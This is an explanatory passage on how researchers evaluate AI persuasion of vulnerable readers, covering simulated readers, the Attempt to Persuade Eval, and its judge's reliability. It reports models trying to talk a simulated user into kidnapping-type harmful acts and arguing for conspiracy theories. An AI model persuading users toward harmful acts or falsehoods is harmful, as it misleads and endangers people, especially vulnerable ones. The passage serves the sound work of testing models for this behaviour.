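Researchers could avoid hurting anyone by using a language model to simulate the vulnerable reader. OpenAI has a test of this kind called MakeMePay, in which one model tries to get another to donate money. Simulated readers are cheap, and researchers can use them in as many versions of an experiment as they like without having to correct anyone's false beliefs afterward.

Language models are a poor substitute for people here, because the experiment depends on how readers with a particular motive treat an argument, and models reproduce that badly. Pate and colleagues checked whether models at least got the direction of each change in opinion right (up, down or not significant). GPT-4o mini did so in 64% of the conditions in the energy experiment but only 17% in the one on oil drilling and immigration. In the two experiments that asked people to rate arguments, every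 model correctly identified the side people found stronger in half of the conditions or fewer.

Those models weren't asked to play anyone in particular. A model told to play a lonely widow would add its own stereotype of lonely widows, so a message that persuades it might not persuade a real one. Simulated readers could still help researchers prepare, for example by showing that the persuading model misinterprets an instruction or that a "tailored" message ignores the profile. After the experiment on people, researchers could repeat it on simulated readers and check whether the six messages rank in the same order. Until someone has shown that they do, a simulated result shouldn't count as evidence about vulnerable people.

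### Testing whether models will try

Researchers can also avoid harming readers by measuring whether a model tries to persuade, instead of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. Its 600 topics are split evenly among six categories, which range from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as kidnapping. The tested model is told to persuade a simulated user who starts out firmly against the claim. A third model then judges whether each reply tries to change the user's beliefs or intentions, however feebly.

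Counting persuasion attempts relies less on the simulated reader, which only has to keep the conversation going. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, also argue that a failed attempt can matter, because a message that doesn't persuade the tested audience may still influence a vulnerable one. That is a good reason to count attempts, but it doesn't show how often a vulnerable reader would be persuaded.

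The judging model agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample of replies, and on 77% of those about clearly harmful acts. The sample left out refusals, which are easy to recognize, and included extra borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher. Replacing the judge with four other models changed the results only modestly. GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on the harmful topics stayed between 56% and 65% with the original simulated user. However, the judge could not grade how strong an attempt was, and did no better than chance at identifying which of 100 levels of intensity the researchers had asked for.

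The most useful finding was that GPT-4o tried to talk the simulated user into 59 of the 100 harmful acts, but refused whenever a user asked directly for help with them. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse requests for help with a crime without also training it not to recommend one.

Scores of this kind go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 tried to persuade on extreme topics at least 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, while GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. A model that refuses on extreme topics may still argue for milder falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues applied the same kind of judge to their fourth experiment,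 they found that Claude Opus 4.6 had argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2.

The test also provides little evidence about companion chatbots. It normally lasts three rounds, and in longer runs the models made fewer attempts to persuade as the conversation drifted off the subject. The model always has an explicit instruction to persuade, so the test can't detect a model that starts persuading on its own.

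Researchers could extend tests that use simulated users to cover vulnerable people without putting anyone at risk. They could keep the topic and instructions the same, but have the simulated user mention being 13, or recently widowed, or convinced that the neighbours are sending signals through the water meter. If a model refused to press the child but pressed the widow as hard as anyone else, its developer would know that it lacked a safeguard for bereaved users.
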